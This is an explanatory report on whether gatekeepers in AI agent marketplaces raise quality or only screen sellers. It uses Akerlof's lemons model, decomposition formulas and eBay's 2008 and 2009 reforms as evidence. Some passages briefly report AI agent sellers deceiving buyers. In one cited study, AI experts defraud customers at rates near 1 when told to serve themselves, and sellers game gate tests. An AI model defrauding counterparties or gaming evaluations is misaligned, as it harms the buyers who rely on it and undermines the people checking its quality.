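# Does AI gatekeeping in agent marketplaces raise quality or only screen participants?

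## What a gatekeeper does in a market of AI agents

An agent marketplace is a market in which AI agents find, hire and pay one another on behalf of people and companies. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as autonomous software that perceives, reasons and acts in digital environments to pursue the goals of a principal, whoever deploys it. A gatekeeper is the person, rule or AI system that decides who may take part in such a market or how visible they are in it. Average quality in a market with a gatekeeper can rise because sellers get better or because the worse ones leave, and an outside observer can easily confuse the two.

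*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) describes a planning agent that splits up a contract review and hands one part to an agent it found in a public registry. The hired agent is asked to summarize the indemnification clauses, which settle who compensates whom for a loss. It returns a summary within seconds that is well organized but wrong. It runs on a smaller, cheaper model that writes fluent legal prose but does not reliably track which party indemnifies which. No error message appears, so the planner pastes the summary into the final document.

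A gatekeeper can sit between the planner and the registry. If forty agents advertise the skill, this automated system gives each of them a few test contracts, drops those that fail, and shows the planner the best five. The forty agents are the counterparties, meaning those the planner could transact with. The tests are meant to measure their underlying quality, which is how well each one serves those it deals with, whatever its test score.

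There are practical reasons to automate this job. Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues (*Virtual Agent Economies*, 2025) expect agents to trade faster and in larger numbers than people can directly oversee. Shahidi and colleagues think people will likely use agents to interview and test other agents.

### Hidden quality

The Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, two protocols through which agents offer services, describe a skill by its name and the inputs it takes. Mittal points out that neither has a field for how often the result is correct. The planner therefore sees the same advertisement from a reliable agent and an overconfident one. Errors also compound when agents subcontract, so a chain of three agents that are each right 85% of the time is right about 61% of the time.

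Longer descriptions don't help much in judging quality, because a language model can write them quickly. In the 20 experimental tool markets of *Toolflation* (2026), sellers running on Claude Opus 5 rewrote their product descriptions on 98% of their turns, and sellers running on GPT-5.6 Sol on 82%. A rewrite may be truthful, but good and bad sellers can both produce one in a moment, so the text alone is weak evidence of quality.

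Customers can fail to notice differences in agent quality even after a trade. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let AI agents bargain over their used belongings. In two of the four parallel runs, participants were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5. The same broken folding bike, with the same buyer and seller, went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Across all repeated items, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet people rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. These were colleagues trading small items, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other markets. It is more worrying that people didn't notice the gap, because reviews and complaints only work when customers can tell that something went wrong.

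*The Market for "Lemons"*, by the economist George Akerlof (1970), is the classic account of what hidden quality does to a market. Its example is second-hand cars, and "lemon" is American slang for a bad one. To put Akerlof's numbers in dollars, suppose that each car is worth between $0 and $2,000 to its owner, with all values equally common, and 50% more to any buyer. Every car ought to change hands, since buyers value it more than its owner does. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so they offer one price for all of them.

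The average car is worth $1,000 to its owner and so $1,500 to a buyer. At a price of $1,500, the owners of the best quarter of the cars keep them. The remaining cars are worth an average of $750 to their owners and $1,125 to a buyer. At $1,125, more owners withdraw, the average value to owners falls to $562.50, and buyers will pay no more than about $844. The price keeps falling by a quarter each round until nobody trades, because at any price up to $2,000 the cars on offer are worth, on average, half that price to their owners and three quarters of it to buyers. If everyone could see each car's quality, and buyers had enough money, trade would have created $500 of value per car.

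Economists call this problem adverse selection. Buyers cannot see which sellers are good, so bad ones can crowd good ones out. This happens because buyers correctly judge what is still on offer and stop buying, whereas gullible buyers would keep trading at a loss. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) infers from this that fully rational AI agents could thin some markets rather than improve them.

Akerlof's model has no gatekeeper, but it is easy to add an inspector who turns away every car worth less than $1,000 to its owner. The remaining cars are worth an average of $1,500 to their owners and $2,250 to buyers, so even the owner of the best car will sell at a price between $2,000 and $2,250. Half the cars now trade, where none did before, although the inspection improved none of them.

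The bar, meaning the measured quality a seller needs in order to pass, could have been lower. With a bar at about $667, the remaining cars average $1,333 and buyers value them at $2,000, just enough to keep the best car on the market. Two thirds of the cars trade. Average quality is lower than behind the strict gate, but the gains from trade are larger, at about $444 for each car in the original stock compared with $375. Average quality behind a gate is therefore a poor guide to how much good the gate does, even when the inspector makes no mistakes.

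### Hidden effort

A gatekeeper in Akerlof's used-car market could only sort the cars, because each car's quality is fixed. An AI agent's quality is partly the seller's choice. The seller can pay for a stronger model, more computation per job and better testing, or save the money. When buyers cannot see that choice, the seller has reason to skimp. Economists call this problem moral hazard and distinguish it from adverse selection, in which buyers cannot see the quality a seller already has.

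In the simulated market of *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), AI sellers face this temptation every round. Each decides in private what quality to produce and what quality to advertise, and good quality costs more to make. Buyers see the advertisement, the price and the seller's reputation, but learn the actual quality only after paying. How an AI seller behaves in such a position seems to depend heavily on its instructions, which buyers cannot see. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) puts AI experts in charge of services that customers cannot judge for themselves, and compares them with human experts from earlier experiments. The human experts cheated at middling rates, while the AI experts' rate of fraud approached either 0 or 1 depending on their objective. It was often near 1 when they were told to serve their own interest or had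 no stated objective.

Effort can also change after a seller has passed a test. Mittal notes that a provider can swap the model behind an advertised agent without telling anyone. This causes drift, where the agent's performance changes while its listing or certificate stays the same.

Still, hidden effort makes improvement possible, since a seller that is holding back can do better. Akerlof pointed out that when buyers judge sellers by a market-wide average, most of the return on good quality goes to the group and very little to the seller who provided it, so sellers have little incentive to improve. In his hiring example, an employer who judges applicants by their group's average gives no individual applicant a reason to train. A gate can restore that incentive if it measures each seller separately and the result affects how much business that seller gets.

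### Four things a gate can do

A gatekeeper's bluntest option is to refuse sellers who fall below its standard, barring them from the market as unlicensed doctors are barred from practice. This protects buyers who would never read a label, but it also removes sellers that some buyers would knowingly have chosen, perhaps for a low price on an easy job.

A badge, or certification, is a visible statement by a third party that a seller meets a standard. It leaves every seller in the market and tells buyers something about some of them. Akerlof counted diplomas and the Nobel Prize as examples. For AI agents, the equivalent is an attestation, a signed statement by an evaluator reporting how an agent did on a test. A badge works only if buyers respond to it. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) describes a user study of how much people respond to such information in a market mixing good and bad AI systems,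 with different levels of disclosure about each system's quality.

Ranking neither refuses agents nor marks them, but the fewer results a buyer considers, the closer ranking comes to refusal. If the planner's search returns forty agents and the planner reads only five, the other thirty-five have no chance of being chosen. Researchers can test whether AI buyers read further than people do, but the question is still open. To help answer it, *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market where consumers' agents choose among restaurants' agents, varies the number of search results and looks for bias toward those at the top.

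The remaining kind of gate imposes a penalty after a bad trade. Akerlof described two old versions: the guarantee, which moves the risk from buyer to seller, and the brand name, which a disappointed customer can avoid next time. In an agent marketplace, the seller might post a warrant, money that it stakes on a claim and loses if someone shows the claim to be false. Payment on delivery is a similar but weaker safeguard. The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work* (2026) describes a live marketplace, run by the crypto exchange OKX, where agents that post work pay only after results arrive.

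Penalties address hidden effort most directly, because they depend on the job the buyer got and not on a test taken months earlier. Mittal says they work when the expected cost of sustaining a false claim exceeds the gain from making it. That depends heavily on detection. Suppose a seller gains $10 by passing off cheap work and has staked $50. If buyers catch one bad job in ten, the seller expects to lose $5 and comes out ahead. If they catch one in two, it expects to lose $25 and is better off doing the job properly. In the contract review, nobody noticed the error, so a warrant of any size would have paid out nothing.

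### What the gate checks

A gatekeeper also has to decide what to check. It can check identity, meaning who runs an agent and whether that party has changed. It can check safety, meaning whether the agent will harm those it deals with, for instance by leaking the contract or running malicious code. It can also check competence, meaning whether the summary is right. An agent can pass any of these checks and fail the others. For example, a well-known company can sell a poor summarizer, while an excellent one sold by an anonymous hobbyist may be sending every contract it reads to a competitor.

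The payments company Circle runs a catalog of more than 600 services for buyer agents. It screens each seller's payout wallet against sanctions lists and keeps testing whether the service responds. The agent that got the indemnification clauses wrong could pass both checks. HubSpot's *Agent tool listing requirements* come closer to checking competence because they ask developers for a video of their completed test runs, but the developer still chooses which tests to show.

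Identity checks affect quality indirectly. In the lemon market of *Agent Bazaar* (2026), one deceiver controls several seller identities, each with its own reputation, so a penalty against one leaves the others free to trade. Shahidi and colleagues raise the same problem for platforms that rely on bans, since a banned person can open another account. A gatekeeper needs some control over identity to tie a bad record to the participant responsible, but it still has to find out how that participant behaved.

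Competence is the hardest of the three to check. A gatekeeper can set a challenge, which is a task whose answer it already knows. But good challenges take effort to design, and sellers may learn to recognize them. Sellers can then game the challenges, raising their scores without improving their quality.

### Improvement, sorting and the amount of trade

Suppose the planner's marketplace reports that 70% of summaries were correct before it installed the gate and 85% are correct now. This could be an improvement effect, where the same agents do better work because they moved to stronger models to pass the test. It could also be a sorting effect, where each agent performs as before but business has moved from the weak agents to the strong ones, or the weak ones have left. Most real cases will probably mix the two, and separating them requires records that follow the same sellers from before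 the gate to after it.

Either effect can come with less trade. Sellers may leave because they fail the test, because it costs too much for a small firm, or because a stronger model raises their costs above what buyers will pay. Participation, meaning how many parties enter or stay in a market and how much they trade, can also rise, as it did when the inspector revived the car market. So readers need to know how many jobs the marketplace now handles to interpret the 85%.

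A buyer who uses only this marketplace might not care which effect produced the number, since the next summary is more likely to be right either way. Buyers who also use other marketplaces have reason to care, because rejected agents can take their fluent, wrong summaries to one with no gate. In that case, sorting has moved the bad work without reducing it. A seller needs to know whether spending on reliability will bring in more business. If the gate only picks out agents that were already good, and a weak agent has no realistic way to pass, it makes sense for its owner to save the money and leave.

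A platform operator can misread why quality rose under a gatekeeper. An operator who mistakes screening for improvement may raise the standard, expecting sellers to get better, and lose them instead. Crediting screening alone is also a mistake if it leads the operator to cut the repeat tests or feedback that had been making sellers better.

In this report, "screening" has its everyday sense of checking counterparties and holding back those that fall short, so a gate that "only screens" produces a sorting effect and no improvement effect. Economists often use the word more narrowly, for cases where the party without the information offers a menu and the other side's choice reveals its type. *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) analyzes this for insurers who cannot tell careful customers from accident-prone ones. An insurer can offer full cover at a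 high rate and partial cover at a low rate. Accident-prone customers choose full cover and careful ones choose partial cover, which reveals their risk without an inspection. An agent marketplace could do something similar by letting sellers choose between a large warrant with high visibility and no warrant with low visibility.

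## How to tell improvement from sorting

The method for separating improvement from sorting comes from research on factories. When an industry becomes more productive, economists ask whether its plants improved or whether the better plants took over more of the work. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan's formula for answering this works equally well for sellers and their quality.

Each seller has a share, which is its fraction of all the jobs done in the market. Multiply each seller's share by its quality, add up the results, and the total is the market's average quality. When shares and qualities both change, the change in the average has three parts:

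change in average quality = Σ (old share × change in quality) + Σ (change in share × old quality) + Σ (change in share × change in quality)

Here Σ means the sum over all sellers. The first sum is the improvement effect, or how much the average would have risen if every seller had kept its old share. The second is the sorting effect, or how much it would have risen if every seller had kept its old quality. The last, the cross term, is positive when the sellers that improve also gain business.

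Suppose three sellers, A, B and C, serve a market, and quality is the fraction of jobs they get right. After the market adds a gate, A does the same work as before, B gets better and C leaves.

| Seller | Share | Quality | Improvement | Sorting | Cross term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 → 0.6 | 0.9 → 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 → 0.4 | 0.7 → 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.2 → 0 | 0.4 → none | 0 | −0.08 | 0 |
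| Market | 1 → 1 | 0.74 → 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Average quality rises by 0.12. A quarter of that is improvement and two thirds is sorting.

The cross term could reasonably count as improvement or sorting. Some economists split it evenly by using the average of the old and new shares, which here would give 0.035 for improvement and 0.085 for sorting. Foster and colleagues prefer to keep it separate, but they note that averaging is less sensitive to errors in the data. For example, if a marketplace measures quality by complaints per job and overcounts B's jobs after the gate, B's share and quality will both look too high, and the formula will produce a cross term from the counting error.

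The formula also doesn't show what caused each effect. In the example, some of the sorting effect comes from business that moved from C to B. If buyers moved because B's work had improved, the improvement caused that part of the sorting effect.

### Sellers who enter or leave

C has no quality after it leaves, so the table counts its whole departure as sorting rather than as a change in quality. C's figure of −0.08 makes it look as if losing the worst seller hurt the market, because the simple formula doesn't compare C's quality with any other seller's. Foster and colleagues measure each seller's quality against the old market average, which was 0.74. C's exit then contributes 0.2 × 0.34 = 0.068, and the shifts in A's and B's shares contribute another 0.012, so the total for sorting is still 0.08.

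Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, compare the sellers who left with those who stayed. A and B together averaged 0.825 before the gate, so C's exit contributes 0.2 × 0.425, or 0.085. The average would have risen by this amount if C had left and nothing else had changed.

The choice of comparison matters more when every seller is getting better. Suppose a new AI model lifts all agents from 0.7 to 0.8, while a fifth of the sellers leave and equally good newcomers take over their business. The turnover adds nothing to quality, but the newcomers score 0.1 above the old average, so the method of Foster and colleagues attributes 0.02 of the gain to entry. Melitz and Polanec compare newcomers with the other sellers active at the same time, so their method attributes none of it to entry. They found that this sort of bias accounted for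 up to 10 percentage points of the 40–50% productivity growth in Slovenian manufacturing between 1995 and 2000. Their comparison is safer for AI agents, because new models keep raising what any seller can do.

The length of the period also matters, because entry and exit can affect the result more over a longer one. Foster and colleagues report that American plants that closed within a year had accounted for 2% of manufacturing jobs at the start, while those that closed within ten years had accounted for 28%.

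### The 2008 change to eBay's feedback

Two teams of economists have tried to separate improvement from sorting after eBay changed its feedback system in May 2008, and they disagree about the answer. Until then, buyers and sellers could rate each other as positive, neutral or negative, and many sellers used their rating as a threat. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan (2018), in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, found that when the buyer rated first, sellers left a negative or neutral rating in 37% of cases where the buyer had done so, compared with 0.04% where the buyer's rating was positive. Buyers had reason to care about their ratings because sellers could turn away a buyer with a bad record, and some buyers also sold under the same name.

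From May 2008, eBay sellers could give buyers only a positive rating or none at all. eBay did not set a minimum standard or exclude anyone. But the change made it safer for buyers to complain honestly, so bad service was more likely to damage a seller's reputation. Sellers could respond by treating buyers better, or carry on as before and risk losing sales.

Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, concluded that sellers had improved. In May 2007 they randomly picked 3,000 users offering items in each of five categories, including laptops, trading cards, and food and wine. They followed the public profiles of these roughly 15,000 users until July 2009.

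Klein and colleagues needed a measure of quality that the new rule did not affect, and eBay had introduced one a year earlier. Buyers could give a seller one to five stars for communication, shipping speed, shipping charges and the accuracy of the description. Sellers saw only their averages, so they could not tell who had given them low ratings. After the rule change, the average star rating rose from 4.71 to 4.76. Because eBay ratings bunch near the top, this was enough to lift a seller from about the 40th percentile to the 60th. The study compared each seller's ratings before and after the change, so the departure of bad sellers cannot explain the rise. Sellers in the lower half gained 0.09 stars, while those in the upper half gained 0.03.

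Klein and colleagues then looked for sorting. They treated a seller as gone once it stopped receiving ordinary feedback. By May 2009, 33% of the lower half and 18% of the upper half had left. But sellers had been leaving before the rule changed, and they found no significant rise in the exit rate afterwards. They also found no drop in activity among the poor sellers who stayed.

Their explanation is that most bad service was easy to fix, so poor sellers preferred improving to giving up a profitable business. In a sample of 470 negative comments from before the change, 43% mentioned poor communication and 12% slow shipping. The explanation seems less convincing for the 38% that mentioned an item never arriving, since a seller who had been keeping the money would have to start sending the goods.

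Hui and colleagues had eBay's own records of every sale in electronics from July 2007 to July 2009. They agreed that sellers had improved, but also found that bad sellers had lost business. Before the rule change, each time a seller retaliated against a buyer in one half-year was followed by about 18 fewer sales in the next. After the change, the figure was more than 70. They paid less attention to exit, because many people who give up selling professionally on eBay come back to sell an old phone. Their estimate of the rise in the exit rate was either 16.5% or 1.6%, depending on whether three or six months without a sale counted as leaving.

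To separate the two effects, Hui and colleagues compared each seller's share of sales and rate of bad outcomes in the three months before the change with the three months after it. They used three measures of bad outcomes, and calculated the sorting effect both with and without the cross term. The six answers ranged from 49% to 77% of the total improvement in the market. Subtracting one version from the other gives the cross term, so their results can be set out in the same way as the example:

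| Measure of bad outcomes | Improvement | Sorting | Cross term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low star ratings | 25% | 77% | −2% |
| Negative or neutral feedback | 40% | 49% | 11% |
| Complaints | 30% | 60% | 10% |

Sorting is larger than improvement on all three measures, although the gap is fairly small for negative feedback.

### Why the two studies disagree

Hui and colleagues object to how Klein and colleagues chose their sellers. The sample dates from May 2007, so anyone in it who was still selling when the rule changed had lasted at least a year and was less likely to quit than a newcomer. Someone who joined in early 2008 and stayed in business by threatening buyers would not be in the data. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that their sample overrepresents large, professional sellers and cannot show entry. Their exit test also leaves out sellers who never received enough star ratings for eBay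 to publish an average, which probably removes many of the people most likely to quit.

This is a fair objection, but I doubt it is the main reason for the disagreement.

Hui and colleagues also ran their own calculation on the Klein data and put sorting at 48–58%. If the choice of sellers fully explained the gap between the two teams' results, the sorting effect should have disappeared. The bigger difference is what each team counted. Klein and colleagues mainly tested whether more sellers left, while Hui and colleagues measured how much business moved from worse sellers to better ones. If C in the example had kept 1% of the trade, an exit test would have found no sorting, even though the sorting effect would have been almost as large.

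The reanalysis warrants some caution because Hui and colleagues report it in a single sentence, without a breakdown by measure. The Klein data also count ratings rather than sales, so market shares calculated from them are approximate.

Klein and colleagues did check whether poor sellers shrank, which makes the conflict harder to explain away. But they measured activity as a running average over as much as a year of ratings, so a sudden fall in sales would look like a slow decline. Their estimates do show a slow decline after the change, with the average for lower-half sellers falling by about 0.6 ratings a month from around 39. However, growth among upper-half sellers stalled at the same time, so the gap between the two groups widened no faster than before. The exit test is not very precise either. About 1.2% of sellers were leaving each month, and the margin of error includes an increase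 of as much as a third in that rate.

The main weakness of Hui and colleagues' calculation is its assumption that every seller would have kept its old share and quality without the new rule. Poor sellers on eBay were already leaving faster than good ones, and a simple before-and-after comparison counts this ordinary turnover as an effect of the rule. Klein and colleagues instead looked for a change in the pace of turnover. Hui and colleagues tried to correct for the problem by predicting each seller's share and quality from the previous year's data, then measuring how far the actual figures differed. This put sorting at 65–85% over three months, higher than in their original calculation.

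That correction accounts for trends already under way, but not for other events in the same months, which Hui and colleagues say they cannot rule out. The United States was in a recession in 2008. Foster and colleagues found that less productive plants tend to lose ground in recessions, and the same may be true of bad eBay sellers. Earlier that year, eBay had also begun using seller ratings to rank search results, which could have sent buyers to better sellers even under the old feedback rule. Klein and colleagues considered several such explanations and judged them unlikely to have caused the rise in star ratings. These explanations seem harder to dismiss for market shares, because a change in search results can shift sales quickly.

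Sorting can also be overstated if sellers get worse just before they leave. Cabral and Hortacsu found that eBay sellers receive more negative feedback than usual just before they exit, perhaps because they have stopped trying. Judging them by their last few months makes them look worse than they normally were, so their departure seems to raise quality more than it did. Suppose C's usual quality was 0.5 and it slipped to 0.4 only because C was planning to quit. The gain from 0.74 to 0.86 would then be 0.02 too large, and the excess would be counted as sorting.

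Klein and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply. Two of them, Klein and Stahl, later wrote *Learning from Online Ratings* (2023) with Hui, one of their critics. That paper studies how quickly ratings reveal a seller's quality, but its review of earlier research does not discuss the dispute.

Both effects were probably substantial. The evidence for improvement is strong, since the same sellers' star ratings rose and both teams found better service. The evidence for sorting is also good, because sales records show that retaliating sellers lost business. How much each effect contributed is much less certain, and there is little reason to expect the same percentages in another market.

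### What an agent marketplace would need to record

On an agent marketplace, an operator can follow sellers over time only if their identities persist. Suppose B closes its account when gating begins and returns as D, with the same owner and a better model. The records show two departures and one arrival, so the measured improvement effect falls to zero and the whole gain of 0.12 looks like sorting. Klein and colleagues worked hard to track eBay users who changed their names, because they would otherwise have counted the name changes as exits.

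Agents make this harder, since a developer may retire an old listing and publish a new one with every upgrade. It makes sense to treat the party that runs the agent as the seller and to record the model version separately. A seller that switches to a stronger model then counts as having improved, which is what a good gate should encourage.

The operator also needs to know how many jobs each seller did each month, including sellers that failed the test or never took it. A list of current sellers is not enough, because an agent can stay listed for months without a customer at almost no cost. Exit is therefore likely to be an even worse guide than it was on eBay. The operator needs to record the total number of jobs separately, because sellers' shares always add up to one however much trade there is.

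Logging the type of job also helps. If A passes the gate and starts to receive harder contracts, its success rate may fall even though it works as well as ever. The formula would show this as a decline in quality unless the operator compared jobs of similar difficulty.

The measure of quality must be independent of the gate. If the operator uses the gate's own test scores, a seller that learns to game the test will appear to have improved. eBay's negative feedback had a related flaw, because the new rule changed how willing buyers were to leave it. The star ratings were a better measure because the rule did not change how buyers gave them.

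For agents, the operator could pay independent graders to check a random sample of finished jobs, and keep the results from the sellers and the gate. Customer reports would not work as well. Buyers on eBay are less willing to share bad experiences than good ones, and the customer in the contract review never noticed the mistake. An agent's work, unlike an eBay seller's, is often a file. If customers allow the marketplace to keep old files, the same grader can mark work from before and after the gate without knowing which is which.

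Measuring improvement takes a fairly large sample. Hui, Klein and Stahl estimate that 25 transactions are enough to tell a good eBay seller from a bad one with more than 95% accuracy, in a model with only those two types. But to have an 80% chance of detecting B's rise from 0.7 to 0.8, graders would need to check nearly 300 of B's jobs before the gate and as many after it. They could check fewer per seller if they only wanted to measure improvement across the whole market, because random errors for different sellers partly cancel out.

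The operator should also measure the effects at more than one date. Hui and colleagues suggest that buyers switch sellers immediately, while sellers take longer to improve. Their figures for negative feedback fit this, since sorting accounts for more of the fall after one month than after three, but their figures for complaints show the reverse. If the operator waits too long, other events can affect the results, such as the tougher standards for seller badges that eBay introduced in 2009.

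Even with good records, an operator cannot observe what would have happened without the gate. Klein and colleagues would have liked to compare eBay with a similar market that kept the old feedback rule, but no such market existed. The operator of an agent marketplace could create a comparison by first introducing the gate in a randomly chosen half of its job categories. If a new model made all agents better, quality would rise in both halves, and only the difference between them would be due to the gate. The operator would still have to track rejected sellers, because any who moved into the categories without a gate would lower quality there and make the gate look more effective than it was.

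## How the height of the bar affects effort

Good records can show whether sellers improved after a marketplace introduced a gate. The gate's design, especially the height of the bar, determines whether sellers had any reason to improve.

### When effort pays

Suppose that passing the gate is worth B to a seller in extra profit. The seller passes with probability a if it makes an effort and with probability b if it doesn't, and the effort costs e. It can expect aB − e if it tries and bB if it doesn't, so effort pays when

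(a − b)B > e

The left-hand side is the most that a seller would sensibly spend on improving. It depends on how much effort raises the chance of passing, so a high pass rate doesn't by itself give sellers a reason to try. Here are four gates where passing is worth $10:

| Gate | Chance with effort (a) | Chance without (b) | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-placed bar | 0.9 | 0.2 | $7.00 |
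| Noisy test | 0.7 | 0.5 | $2.00 |
| Very high bar | 0.1 | 0 | $1.00 |
| Very low bar | 1 | 0.95 | $0.50 |

Suppose it costs $3 per period to make a contract summarizer reliable. Its owner will pay only if the bar is well placed. If the bar is very high, the money is probably wasted because the agent will usually fail anyway. If the bar is very low, the agent would pass without the improvement.

A single bar motivates mainly the sellers whose agents are near it, because excellent agents pass without further effort and very weak ones fail whatever their sellers do. The operator therefore needs to know how many sellers are near the bar.

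The value of passing also changes with the bar. Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus (2014), in *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification*, studied a badge on eBay's British site and found that it was worth more where fewer sellers held one. A higher bar can therefore raise B while it lowers a. But B would have to rise a great deal, to $70, for the very high bar in the table to justify the same spending as the well-placed one.

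Free retakes reduce the incentive to make an effort when the bar is well placed, but increase it when the bar is very high. Suppose sellers can take the test five times, with independent luck each time. With the well-placed bar, a seller that makes no effort has a 67% chance of passing, and the most it is worth spending on effort falls from $7 to about $3.30. With the very high bar, a seller that makes an effort has a 41% chance of passing, and the most it is worth spending rises from $1 to $4.10.

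### A badge with three types of seller

The effort condition takes B as given, but in a real market B depends on what buyers will pay sellers with and without a badge. Those prices depend on which sellers enter and which of them make an effort. *Raising the Bar* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019) presents a small model that solves for B, prices, entry and effort together.

The model has three types of seller. Weak sellers can produce only low quality, and strong sellers always produce high quality. Mid-range sellers produce medium quality without effort and high quality with it. The cost of effort varies among mid-range sellers, and the cost of entering the market varies among all sellers. Buyers see only whether a seller has a badge, and they pay a price equal to the average quality of sellers with the same badge status.

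The model doesn't specify numbers, so suppose that buyers value low quality at $2, medium quality at $6 and high quality at $10. There are 100 potential sellers of each type. Their entry costs are spread evenly from $0 to $10, and the mid-range sellers' effort costs are spread evenly from $0 to $10.50.

A lax badge requires only medium quality, so strong and mid-range sellers all qualify. Buyers pay them $8, halfway between the values of medium and high quality, and pay $2 to sellers without a badge. A mid-range seller gets the badge whether or not it tries, so a and b are both 1, effort earns nothing, and nobody tries.

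A strict badge requires high quality. Buyers now pay $10 to a seller with a badge. A mid-range seller that makes no effort goes without a badge, like the weak sellers, but it raises that group's average quality, so buyers pay sellers without a badge $3. Since the badge brings in $7 more, a mid-range seller that could cover its entry cost with $3 makes the effort if it costs less than $7. One that couldn't cover its entry cost with $3 enters only if its entry and effort costs total less than $10.

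The whole market then looks like this:

| | Lax badge | Strict badge |
|---|---|---|
| Price with a badge | $8 | $10 |
| Price without a badge | $2 | $3 |
| Weak sellers in the market | 20 | 30 |
| Mid-range sellers who don't try | 80 | 10 |
| Mid-range sellers who try | 0 | 43 |
| Strong sellers in the market | 80 | 100 |
| Average quality | $7.33 | $8.47 |

More strong sellers enter under the strict badge because buyers no longer confuse them with mid-range ones. More weak sellers enter too. Only weak sellers lack the lax badge, but some decent sellers also lack the strict one, so buyers offer sellers without it a little more.

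The paper's claim that fewer mid-range sellers enter under the strict badge holds in this example but not for every set of costs. A mid-range seller whose effort costs less than $2 keeps more than $8 after paying for it, so it is better off than before. If most mid-range sellers had costs that low, more of them would enter. In either case, fewer sellers supply medium quality, so the prediction that quality spreads toward both ends still holds.

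Average quality rises in the example because some mid-range sellers do better work (improvement), while others stay out and strong newcomers arrive (sorting). How much comes from improvement depends on what effort costs, which an operator usually cannot know in advance. If effort cost every mid-range seller more than $8, even the largest possible difference between the two prices would not cover it, so none of them would try and the strict badge would only sort sellers.

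### eBay's stricter badge of 2009

eBay made almost exactly this change in September 2009, a year after it stopped sellers from giving buyers negative feedback. Its old Powerseller badge required 90 days on the site and three consecutive months with sales of at least 100 items or $1,000. Sellers also needed 98% positive feedback and an average of 4.6 stars out of 5. The quality part was not very demanding, since the average seller on eBay had over 99% positive feedback.

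The new Top Rated Seller badge kept these requirements and added minimums of 100 sales and $3,000 in revenue over the past year. Sellers also had to keep their one- and two-star ratings below 0.5% of sales, or below two in total. The same limits applied to complaints to eBay, which had not counted toward the old badge. The share of sellers with a badge fell from about 10% to 4%.

Hui and colleagues used eBay's internal records to follow about 400 product categories, such as digital cameras and lamps, from a year before the change to a year after it. The new criteria were the same in every category, but the share of existing badge holders who would lose the badge under them ranged from under 10% in some categories to as much as 50% in others. The researchers tested whether the categories that stood to lose more badges also changed more in other ways. This comparison removes the effects of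 anything that affected all of eBay equally.

The measure of quality was the share of a seller's sales that received a positive rating. Unhappy buyers often leave no rating, so this measure counts a missing rating against the seller.

#### New entrants

For every extra 10% of badged sellers that a category stood to lose, it gained 1.2% more entrants in the first three months. This effect was no longer detectable by the second half of the year. The entrants' quality also rose by 0.6 percentage points over three months, and was still 0.4 points higher after seven to twelve months.

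Much of this looks like sorting. About 87% of the entrants already sold on eBay and were moving into a new category, and the more affected categories attracted more sellers who had earned a badge elsewhere on the site. When a good lamp seller starts selling cameras, the average quality of camera sellers rises even though no seller has improved.

The evidence that entry rose at both ends of the quality range is much stronger for the top than for the bottom. When Hui and colleagues ranked entrants by quality, the top fifth were clearly better after the change than the top fifth before it. The lowest-ranked entrants were somewhat worse, as the model predicts, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. This test covered only the 228 categories with enough entrants. It also left out anyone who sold nothing in their second year, which probably removed some of the worst sellers. Hui later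 told the American Economic Association, for its article *Market design and third-party certificates* (2023), that a higher bar also brings "more entry of very low-quality sellers," a claim the 2019 figures support only weakly.

#### Sellers already in the market

Existing sellers as a whole showed no clear improvement. Hui and colleagues then split them into four groups by whether they had held the old badge and whether their record met the new criteria. Over the first six months, only sellers who had held the old badge but did not meet the new criteria showed a statistically significant improvement.

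Within that group, the gain came from sellers who regained a badge within three months. Their quality rose by 0.8 points over three months and 1.2 points over six for every extra 10% of badges at risk in their category. Sellers who did not regain one showed no clear change in that time. This fits the effort condition, since sellers who had just missed the bar had the most to gain from trying.

A problem with this comparison is that sellers regain a badge when their record improves, so a group chosen for having regained it will tend to show improvement. Some may have had bad luck before the change and a normal few months afterward. Bad luck should be about as common in a lightly affected category, so comparing categories reduces this problem, though it may not remove it.

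The improvement also seems to have spread further than the paper's summary suggests. Its figures for months seven to twelve show significant gains among sellers who had kept their badge throughout, and smaller ones among those who had lost it and not quickly regained it. Perhaps these sellers needed longer to change how they worked, or feared losing the badge at a later review. An operator that checked only at three months would have missed the gains in both groups.

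#### Prices and buyers

Prices moved as the model predicts. Hui and colleagues compared each sale with the average price of the same new product. Over three months, sellers who had a badge before and after the change got about 5.4% more, those without one in either period got 2.7% more, and those who lost their badge got about 0.6% less. In the model, sellers who never had a badge gain because better sellers have just joined their group, not because of anything they did themselves.

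The researchers used auctions, which made up about half of eBay's listings, to estimate the benefit to buyers. The winner of an eBay auction pays roughly the second-highest bid, so bidders have reason to bid the most they are willing to pay. The gap between the winner's bid and the price therefore roughly measures what the buyer gained. This gap grew by about 2% on average, with wide differences between categories.

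Hui and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope estimate. It adjusts for the product and the season but does not compare harder-hit categories with others, so anything else that changed on eBay at the time could have contributed. It also leaves out what sellers spent to improve.

All these figures come from the August 2019 version of the study, and the estimates changed between drafts. *Certification, Reputation and Entry* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2018), an earlier draft, reported a 3% rise in entry, compared with 1.2% in the 2019 version. The 2023 published article, also titled *Raising the Bar* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues), still reports that the data support the model. The direction of the effects is therefore more reliable than their size. According to the AEA article, buyers gained mostly in markets with more complaints, where they may care more about quality.

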